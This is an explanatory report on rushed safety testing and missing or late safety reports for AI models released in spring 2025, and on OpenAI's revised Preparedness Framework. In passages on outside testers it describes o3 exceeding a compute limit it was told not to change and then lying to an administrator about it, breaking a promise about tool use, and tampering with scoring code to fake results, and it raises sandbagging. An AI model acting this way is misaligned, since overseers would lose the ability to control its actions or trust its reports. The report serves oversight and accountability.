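# Shortened safety testing and missing safety reports in the AI releases of spring 2025

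## What safety reports are and what the companies had promised

Before releasing a large AI model, a company normally tests it for safety, and around the time of release it publishes a report on the tests and their results. In the spring of 2025 several leading companies departed from this practice. Critics accused OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta of releasing major models after less testing than before, or with safety reports that were late, thin or missing. Many observers blamed a race that began with the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, that January. The companies had answers to some of these charges, but the answers often depended on whether a given model was a "frontier model" (one at or beyond the most capable then available), or whether a trial version counted as a release. The exact wording of the companies' promises therefore matters, and it was looser than much of the press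 coverage suggested.

### How companies test a model before release

Pre-release testing means the safety and capability tests that a company or invited outsiders run on a model before the public can use it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the company's routine. Staff first run automated tests on a candidate model, using large fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced employees then talk to the model to see whether anything feels wrong. The company also runs safety tests that can block the launch. These mostly concern harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, though OpenAI also tests how the model answers people who ask about suicide or their health.

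Models that may be at the frontier go through two more kinds of test. In dangerous-capability tests, staff check whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. In red-teaming, people inside and outside the company act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. As a last step before deciding whether to launch, OpenAI tries the model on a small share of users and compares their ratings with those for the old version.

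Finished models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal doesn't show testers of dangerous capabilities what a model could do for someone who got around it. Testers therefore prefer to use a version without that training, or to fine-tune the model (train it further on data they choose) to find out what a determined misuser might get from it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts such access by depth. With black-box access, which is often all that outside testers get, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers and the ability to fine-tune it, and white-box access exposes the whole model.

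An outside tester is an organisation that tests a model it did not develop. The best known are METR and Apollo Research, both non-profits, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The developer usually decides whether to invite them, what to show them and for how long. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. Anthropic gave outside testers one week with Claude Sonnet 4, which it released in May 2025. Under the European Union's later code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least twenty business days is appropriate for most models.

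Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, testers can run existing benchmarks and try basic attacks, but usually cannot design new tests, build the software that lets a model use tools, or rerun a test that broke. Such a short period may well be enough to find an obvious problem, but finding none is weak evidence that the model has none. More time does not solve every problem with testing, either. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

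Longer testing windows tie up the company's staff and can delay the launch, and deeper access raises the risk that trade secrets leak. Testers who start early also often work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, while the company goes on training. Over twenty working days the model can change so much that their results no longer apply to the version the public gets. A company that wants outsiders to test the final version and also wants to release it promptly will tend to give them very little time. Access was also still limited as of September 2026. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside testers had never worked inside a developer's live internal systems, and METR had piloted the first such assessment only that March.

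### What a system card contains

The safety report originated in a 2018 paper by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which suggested that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a record of one or two pages, called a model card. The card would give the model's maker, date and version, its intended and unsuitable uses, the data and measures used to test it, and the results, broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The paper's two worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. The cards were meant for developers choosing a model, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by the model's decisions. The paper said a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

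Companies now publish much longer documents called "model cards" or "system cards". *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) explains that a model card documents a single model, while a system card covers the whole product around it, because much of the risk arises there. But companies use the names loosely. Under either name, the document describes a model's abilities, limits, safety tests and their results. For a frontier model, readers look mainly for the dangerous-capability results, the red-teaming, and which outsiders tested the model and what they found. Outside researchers and governments use the document to check the company's claims, and they often have little else to go on.

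No common standard sets what a safety report must contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared the documentation of several recent models and found large differences. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, with red-teaming by several outside organisations and tests for deception. The document for Meta's Llama 4 emphasised topics including the model's environmental footprint, how to compress it, and its safeguards. Across 100 model cards, technical categories of information appeared more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical ones often appeared less than half the time.

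### Testing can fail without reporting, and reporting without testing

Two episodes from April 2025 show the difference. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. The update had done well in automated tests, and trial users had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a frank account of what its tests had missed on 2 May. The company also admitted that it had communicated poorly about the update, but the main failure was in the testing.

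The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro was that Google had released it in late March without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson, when asked, said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". If that is right, Google was late only with the report, not the testing.

Without a safety report, nobody outside the company can tell whether a model was tested well. Publishing the report late is the lesser fault if the testing was sound, but the delay deprives outsiders of the main way to check that.

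### The White House commitments, July 2023

Seven companies signed the first of the three promises in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Elon Musk's company xAI never signed.

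The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, two of which matter most here. Under the first, companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases within scope. Under the sixth, they promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

- the safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to disclose them;
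- limitations in performance that bear on how people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as bias;
- the results of adversarial testing.

The July 2023 commitments applied only to models "within scope", meaning those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear what "current" means two years later. If it means the frontier of July 2023, nearly every major model of 2025 was covered, but if it means the frontier when a model is released, only a model that beats every rival on the market is covered. Nolan and Kahn took it to mean the state of the art at the time, and thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly within scope.

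The White House changed which models the commitments cover for the companies that signed in September. The September document, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has already produced. That includes a lagging company's new flagship even if a rival's model is better, but not smaller and cheaper models that are less powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues describe the change as a modification of the commitments in general, but the September document contains no statement that the seven July signatories, which included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, accepted the new wording.

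The reports have no deadline. The numbered commitment in the July text, which is the part the companies undertook, gives no date, so a company that publishes a month after launch can claim to have kept to the letter of it. The White House's introduction to the text does suggest publication by launch day, because it includes making test results public in the duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public."

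The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. The law firm DWT, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), said the commitments provided "some measure of accountability" until binding rules arrived. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in early 2025, but that order was separate from the commitments, so rescinding it did not by itself release the companies from them.

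### The G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023

The second promise is harder to attribute to particular companies. The G7 governments published the code on 30 October 2023, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). It is "voluntary guidance" in eleven actions that organisations "may endorse", and it has no list of signatories. Inflection AI declared its support in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, alongside what it called a group of leading AI companies. Nolan and Kahn count Google among the companies that committed to comply.

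The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers more releases on paper than the White House text does. Under its third action, developers should publish transparency reports with meaningful information "for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". The reports should cover much the same ground as the White House ones. "Advanced" means the most advanced foundation models and generative systems, but a model need not outperform any particular rival or predecessor to qualify. The code is less forceful than the White House text, since this passage uses "should" throughout. It sets no deadline for a model's report and no penalty.

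The governments had promised to develop monitoring tools. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, launched one, a framework through which companies could report how they applied the code (OECD, 2025). The OECD named thirteen developers that had pledged to complete it, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta or xAI, and invited the first reports by 15 April 2025. The reports covered a company's general practices, so a company could file one on time without having published anything about its newest model.

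### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The third promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI summit that the UK and South Korea hosted. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* gives this date, though some press reports, including an August article in Fortune (2025), wrongly place the commitments in February 2024. Sixteen companies signed up at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and, this time, xAI. More joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additions on 7 February 2025. Nvidia was among the later signatories, MLex (2025) reported.

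The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition is broader than the July 2023 wording because it includes models that only equal the best existing ones. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, the companies promised to assess the risks of such models before deploying them, to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

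The text promises less about publishing reports than its reputation suggests. In its preamble, the companies affirm a list of "current best practices" that includes reporting publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations. This repeats the heading of the sixth White House commitment almost word for word, but omits the sentence beneath it that promised a report for each significant release. The numbered paragraphs on transparency cover risk management instead. In paragraph VII, the companies promise openness about how they implement it, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share any details they withhold with trusted parties such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply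 by stating that no outsiders did.

The only firm deadline was for a different document, the safety framework, which sets out a company's rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Each company was to publish one by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. There was no penalty for missing that date, and several companies missed it by a wide margin. METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among signatories that had still published no framework. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments the day they were announced but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

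The companies in question had not all made the same promises.

| Company | White House commitments | Pledged to report on the G7 code (February 2025) | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes, July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, July 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes, July 2023 | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |

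The White House text contains the clearest duty to publish a report for each major release, but xAI did not sign it. The case against xAI therefore has to rely on the vaguer Seoul wording and the framework deadline. The strongest charge against the other companies is that they broke the White House commitment. Whether they did depends on how one reads "within scope" and how late a report can be before it counts as missing. None of the three texts mentions preview releases, which a company opens to the public but labels experimental. On a plain reading, a model that anyone can use is a public release whatever its label, but none of the texts explicitly forbids a company from waiting to publish its report until it declares the product finished.

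### DeepSeek-R1 and the releases that followed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and DeepSeek reported results close to those of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. R1 is also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model and run it. American companies that charged for access to closed models now had a rival that gave a comparable one away. Reports that DeepSeek had not needed the most powerful chips also unsettled investors, and MLex noted that the share price of Nvidia, which makes those chips, plummeted.

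The main releases of the next four months came close together. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says OpenAI launched two of them, Deep Research and GPT-4.1, before publishing a safety report.

- **20 January:** DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1.
- **31 January:** OpenAI releases o3-mini, a small reasoning model.
- **2 February:** OpenAI launches Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports.
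- **17 February:** xAI releases Grok 3.
- **24 February:** Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- **27 February:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 as a "research preview".
- **25 March:** Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the label "experimental".
- **5 April:** Meta releases the first Llama 4 models, which are open-weight.
- **14 April:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 to software developers.
- **16 April:** OpenAI releases the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.
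- **24–25 April:** OpenAI rolls out the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which it starts to withdraw on 28 April.
- **22 May:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

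## OpenAI's o3 and the report that testing had shrunk from months to days

OpenAI published a long system card for o3 on the day it released the model, 16 April 2025, so the complaint was about the testing. Five days earlier, the Financial Times had reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now got "just days" to evaluate a new model, down from several months. Testers feared that the company was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. In its reported answers, OpenAI defended the quality of its testing but did not dispute that the time had shrunk. Outsiders can check only part of either account, mostly against the system card and METR's published work.

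### What the eight sources said

The newspaper relied on eight unnamed people. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), they were OpenAI staff or outside testers, so most were presumably describing deadlines they had worked to themselves. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that they thought testing had become less thorough as well as shorter, with fewer resources for reducing the risks. Some o3 testers had less than a week. One current tester called the haste reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", a remark that City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats.

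The sources compared this with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after six months of testing. TechBriefly reports that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into that period. If that is right, a one-week test would have missed them.

It needs some discounting, though. GPT-4's testers were probably working out how to test such a model as they went along, and by 2025 testers had ready-made sets of tasks for many of the same dangers. What took two months to discover in 2022 might take a few days now. OpenAI's drop from six months to a few days also began before o3. METR had only six days with an earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published access times that miclchen compiled with AI help and spot-checked.

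The sources also complained that OpenAI had run one kind of promised test only on older, less capable models. The company had committed to building specialised versions of its models to see whether someone could misuse them, for example to develop a biological weapon, as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains. This is expensive because the company has to assemble a dataset on the dangerous subject, fine-tune the model on it and bring in outside experts. In its January 2025 safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning, but it gave no such result for its newer models. In a passage reprinted by Outsource Accelerator, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said "the public deserves to know" if the company was not keeping its commitment.

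The complaint about fine-tuning is arguably more serious than the one about testing lasting only days, because even six months of testing an unmodified model would not show what it could do after fine-tuning.

OpenAI often ran its safety tests on checkpoints and then kept changing the model before release. A former member of the technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a model that differs from the one the company evaluated. The sources attribute the haste to competition, and The Decoder lists Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals.

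### OpenAI's reply

Johannes Heidecke, the head of OpenAI's safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard procedure existed for things like fine-tuning. It considered its own methods best practice and said it documented them openly.

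The point about automation has some merit. In the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reports that it ran automated evaluations throughout training and on intermediate versions, then again on the versions it was about to launch. A company that works this way does not need to set aside months at the end, so an employee who got only a few days for the last round could be right about the deadline even if the whole process took longer. The argument does not apply to outside testers, who normally get the model only when it is nearly finished.

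Automation also has a drawback, which is easier to see with GPT-4.5, the large model that OpenAI had released in February. In its system card, OpenAI (2025) explains that it chose to rerun two sets of attacks from the red-teaming of earlier models instead of having people red-team GPT-4.5 directly. The attacks were still effective, since GPT-4.5 avoided an unsafe answer only 51% of the time on the first set and 46% on the second, slightly better than GPT-4o on both. Reusing them was therefore a reasonable way to save time, but it could only show how GPT-4.5 responded to attacks that people had already thought of. OpenAI wrote that November, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), that outside assessments help protect against blind spots.

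Some independent evidence supports the claim about checkpoints. METR tested an earlier version of o3 before release, and *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) mentions that METR later saw similar results on the public version. That covers one kind of behaviour, and METR could confirm the similarity only by checking the released model. OpenAI's final round of automated tests provides the same check for the dangers those tests cover. For everything else, outsiders have to take the company's word that the last changes made no difference.

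OpenAI's answer on fine-tuning is the weakest of the three. It did test "helpful-only" versions of o3, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests. These versions get around the model's refusals, but they don't show what o3 could do after someone had trained it on specialised virology data, which was the test the sources meant.

The omission matters more for o3 than for a weak model because OpenAI thought o3 was close to a risk threshold. Several of its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. That ability would have put them at the "High" level of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. On multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge behind such work, o3 scored above 63%, a mark that only the top fifth of PhD-level experts reach, but below the experts' consensus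 score of 80%. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews these results, decided that o3 did not reach "High" in any category. OpenAI also warned in the card that its results were a lower bound and that further fine-tuning might bring out more capability. A modest gain from specialised fine-tuning could change the classification of a model this close to the threshold, and OpenAI published no estimate of that gain.

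A week after the article appeared, the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about it. A spokesperson pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had just revised. The revisions included a change to its rule on fine-tuned models.

### How "days", 15 days and four months can all be true

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, and invited safety researchers to apply for early access the same day. Counting from that date gives almost four months of possible testing, which seems to directly contradict the Financial Times report.

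But the December version of o3, now known as o3-preview, was a different model from the public one. OpenAI confirmed this when ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a reasoning benchmark called ARC-AGI, tested the public version in April, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The preview handled only text, while the public o3 also takes images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and products. On the first version of the benchmark, the preview scored 76% on its low-compute setting. The public model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium.

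Those scores are not directly comparable, because the preview could spend more computing power on each question and its training data had included three quarters of the benchmark. Even so, a safety result from December or January would have been of little use in judging the product that OpenAI released in April. For instance, a researcher with the preview could not have tried an attack that used an image, because the preview could not process images.

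For part of those four months, OpenAI did not plan to release o3 on its own. A blog post that Longterm Wiki lists as *OpenAI o3 Benchmarks and Comparison to o1* recounts that the company meant to fold the model into GPT-5 until 4 April, when chief executive Sam Altman said o3 would come out in "a couple of weeks" after all. OpenAI released it twelve days later. A late change of plan could explain why some testers suddenly faced very short deadlines, though no public evidence shows that it did.

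METR's evaluation was longer than the ones the newspaper described. OpenAI said it spanned 15 days and covered earlier checkpoints of both o3 and the smaller o4-mini. METR described it as "only three weeks" in its report, as quoted by miclchen. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days. Either way, METR had started by the beginning of April, before Altman's announcement and well before the newspaper's article.

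The three figures are compatible. The newspaper reported only that some testers had less than a week. METR had about three weeks with checkpoints of two models, and almost four months passed between the first announcement of o3 and the release of a different model under the same name. The four-month figure is the least useful for judging how well OpenAI tested the model it released.

OpenAI named five outside organisations in its account of the testing, and disclosed how long the work took for only one.

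| Outside tester | What it tested o3 and o4-mini for | Time disclosed in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Autonomous work on software and AI research | 15 days |
| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | None |
| Pattern Labs | Skill at cyberattacks | None |
| US AI Safety Institute | Cyber and biological abilities | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous abilities, and an early version of the safeguards | None |

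The last two are government bodies, and their involvement counts in OpenAI's favour, since a company that was simply rushing could have skipped them. But OpenAI's account of their early access includes no findings from either. OpenAI also writes that outside testers received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints, yet its description of METR's work mentions only earlier checkpoints. Perhaps the final version reached METR too late for it to run everything again. Readers can't work out from the system card how long any outside tester spent with the model that OpenAI released.

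### What METR found in that time

METR studies whether AI systems could work on their own for long enough, and well enough, to become dangerous. It accepts no payment for this work, according to its list of *Evaluation reports*, but it depends on companies for early access. Its main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model working as an agent can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It put o3 at about 1 hour 30 minutes and o4-mini at about 1 hour 15 minutes. Both did better than any other public model and better than METR had projected from the earlier trend.

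METR also found that o3 sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR detected attempts in roughly 1% of all runs, but they were much more common on some tasks. When asked to make a piece of code for a graphics chip run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. In some cases it replaced the functions that measured time so that they recorded an implausibly fast result. METR counted successful cheats as failures when it calculated the time horizon, so they did not inflate the figure of 1 hour 30 minutes.

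METR did not think these results showed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it acknowledged that its testing was limited. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reproduces TechCrunch's quotation from METR, which said it had worked in a relatively short time and "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds". A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run code, use tools and recover from its mistakes, and a good one can raise a model's performance considerably. METR expected that more work on scaffolds would produce higher scores on its benchmarks, so the time horizon is better read as a lower bound, and the test may have understated what o3 could do.

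In February, METR had even less time with GPT-4.5. OpenAI gave it access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days, and METR ran what the system card calls "quick experiments", using a scaffold suited to o1 rather than GPT-4.5. It estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes, which is not strictly comparable with o3's because METR updated its set of tasks before testing o3. OpenAI also shared some of its own test results, which were consistent with METR's finding that GPT-4.5 performed somewhere between GPT-4o and o1.

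METR thought that checking a developer's own results this way was promising, and it does let a tester cover more in a week, but the check is only as good as the results the developer chooses to share. One week is easier to defend for GPT-4.5 than it would have been for o3, because OpenAI stated that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of the dangerous-capability tests.

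The experience of METR, the outside tester with the best public record in this period, therefore does not quite fit the story of testing that shrank from months to days. Its testing time rose from six days with o1-preview in September 2024 to seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and fifteen with o3 in April. The newspaper's sources may well have been right about their own deadlines, and three weeks is still much less than six months.

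### What the other testers found

Apollo Research tested for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend. It gave the models a goal, pushed them hard to follow it, and watched whether they resorted to deception. Both o3 and o4-mini schemed less than o1, but they did deceive. In one test, the model had a limit of 100 computing credits for an urgent job and was told not to change it. It raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked, it claimed to have stayed within the original allowance and made up another explanation. In a different test, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it anyway. Apollo thought such behaviour was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm but could cause smaller harms, such as a model misleading a user about a mistake in its code.

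Pattern Labs, a security company, tested the models on 36 hacking challenges. o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It sometimes treated a small setback as a complete failure and abandoned a plan that had been working. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

None of the outside testers whose conclusions OpenAI published thought o3 was too dangerous to release. That is some evidence that the short testing did no great harm here, but it comes from the same short tests that may have been inadequate.

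### What longer testing could and could not have found

METR kept studying o3 after the release, and its findings by 5 June, seven weeks later, give a fair idea of how useful more testing time was. It reported that on another task, speeding up a training script, o3 had eventually cheated in every run. An outsider later repeated the experiment and got the same result in 10 out of 10 runs, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*.

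METR had also asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans was what the user intended. It answered "no" every time, so it had not simply misunderstood the task. METR then added different instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of the 20 runs.

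METR also suspects that its counts are too low. It searched for cheating mostly by inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores and by having another AI model read the transcripts. On older runs by one of Anthropic's models, both methods caught the same two cases of cheating, the AI model caught two more, and inspecting high scores caught one more. People then have to check the suspected cases by hand, which can mean reading the code closely. In the tasks where METR reviewed every run manually, it found far more attempts to cheat than it had found from high scores, because many attempts fail. This work is slow, and more weeks before the release would have helped with it.

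With more weeks, METR might also have built better scaffolds and so found out how capable o3 really was. OpenAI would also have had time to fine-tune o3 on dangerous material, if it had wanted to.

It is less clear that any of this would have changed the decision to release. METR had already found the cheating during its three weeks of testing, and OpenAI had disclosed it in the system card on launch day. The later work showed that the problem was more persistent than the early figures suggested, but METR still described the cheating it had seen as relatively benign, because o3 cheated openly and the resulting code usually failed in obvious ways. Some defenders of quick releases would add that METR did this work on a model that was already public, and that much of what anyone knows about a model comes from studying it after release. That argument is fair for a model with o3's abilities, but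 it would be a poor one for a model that could do serious damage in its first seven weeks.

More time would not have settled some other questions, most importantly whether o3 was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its real ability in tests. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but sandbagging would not necessarily show up there, even with another month of reading. Users mostly cannot see o3's chain of thought, the intermediate steps in its reasoning, and Charnock and colleagues note that access to it helps testers tell apparent underperformance from a real limit. OpenAI added a section on the chain of thought to the web version of its system card on 24 April, eight days after the launch.

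OpenAI later gave METR limited access to o3's reasoning. METR wrote an automated classifier to detect reasoning about cheating. OpenAI ran it over 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent back the 15 most suspicious cases, along with 10 chosen at random. The reasoning matched what o3 had described in its answers.

METR did a much more extensive evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It used AI to review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI a checklist of questions about anything that might make the results misleading. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR wrote that the review helped it determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, a question it had been unable to settle for o3. The evaluation took three weeks, the same time METR reported for o3.

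## OpenAI's change to its safety rules in April 2025

On 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI replaced its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, with a version that narrowed some of its testing duties. A clause in the new version lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The clause covers only safeguards on models more dangerous than any OpenAI thought it had at the time, and it does not allow the company to shorten tests or withhold reports. Critics read it more broadly, as a sign that competition now governed the company's safety decisions.

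OpenAI published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023. It labelled the replacement, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
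| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or below with safeguards in place | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, for models at High or above |
| Fine-tuned versions | Tests on versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning as an example, where OpenAI will release the weights |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside evaluation where OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible |
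| Rivals' conduct | No provision | May justify weaker safeguards, on conditions |

### Categories and thresholds

In version 2, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could do meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also promises to study abilities that worry it but don't meet all five criteria, which it calls "research categories". These include sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and autonomous replication (a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help).

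Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that several experts praised the clearer categories and the attention to replication and to models that evade safeguards. The praise is hard to justify for replication. Under the 2023 rules, a model that could "survive and replicate in the wild" with little instruction counted as critical, and OpenAI could not have developed it further without reducing the risk. Version 2 sets no threshold for replication. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this demotion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* because he thought models were already getting close to being able to replicate.

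OpenAI made some thresholds for the tracked risks stricter and others looser. The cybersecurity threshold became stricter. A model used to reach the critical level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", but now it only has to do so in many well-defended critical systems. The self-improvement threshold became looser. Fully autonomous AI research was once enough for the critical level, but version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. In biology, Mowshowitz thought the new thresholds were stronger, although OpenAI also dropped one of the old triggers for "critical", a model that would let anyone create a known threat.

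Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after OpenAI had added safeguards. The company could already release a model with highly dangerous abilities if it thought the safeguards were good enough. Mowshowitz concluded that the two versions of the rules work the same way in this respect.

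OpenAI did change how it judges the safeguards. In 2023 it planned to rerun its dangerous-capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. Version 2 drops this method as "flawed" and has OpenAI assess each safeguard separately. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman agreed that the old method was flawed, because users can get around a model's refusals. But the old standard of "medium" at least had a written definition, and he found the new standard of "sufficiently minimize" so vague that it hardly committed the company to anything.

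### Persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework included persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk. A model would be rated "high" if it could influence people as effectively as someone able to change a whole country's opinions, and "critical" if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category, saying that such risks do not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would instead address them by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse after release.

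Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the removal was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to measure before release. Stein-Perlman also agreed with the removal. Mowshowitz made the better case against it by arguing that a very persuasive model could convince people that nothing was wrong, so the harm might be hard to reverse even though it built up slowly. His argument applies mainly to models far more persuasive than those of 2025.

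Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised the broader worry that companies might downgrade a risk just as their models began to approach it. OpenAI's "medium" rating of its o1 model for persuasion gives this worry some support. But the company kept tracking biological risk, the area where o3 came closest to "High".

OpenAI has since listed manipulation as a risk again, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that it wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. The company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

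### Fine-tuning and Steven Adler's criticism

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models, a promise the Financial Times' sources accused it of neglecting. Version 2 commits the company to testing a version that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds available. It mentions fine-tuning only as an example of a suitable method "if the weights will be released". OpenAI normally doesn't release its weights, so the commitment to fine-tuned tests no longer covers most of its models.

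A reasonable argument for the change is that people who can only send prompts to a model cannot fine-tune it, and OpenAI says that letting customers fine-tune an existing model can require a new evaluation. However, someone who stole the weights could also fine-tune them. The 2023 framework covered that danger because OpenAI meant to use the worst-case results to decide how heavily to guard a model.

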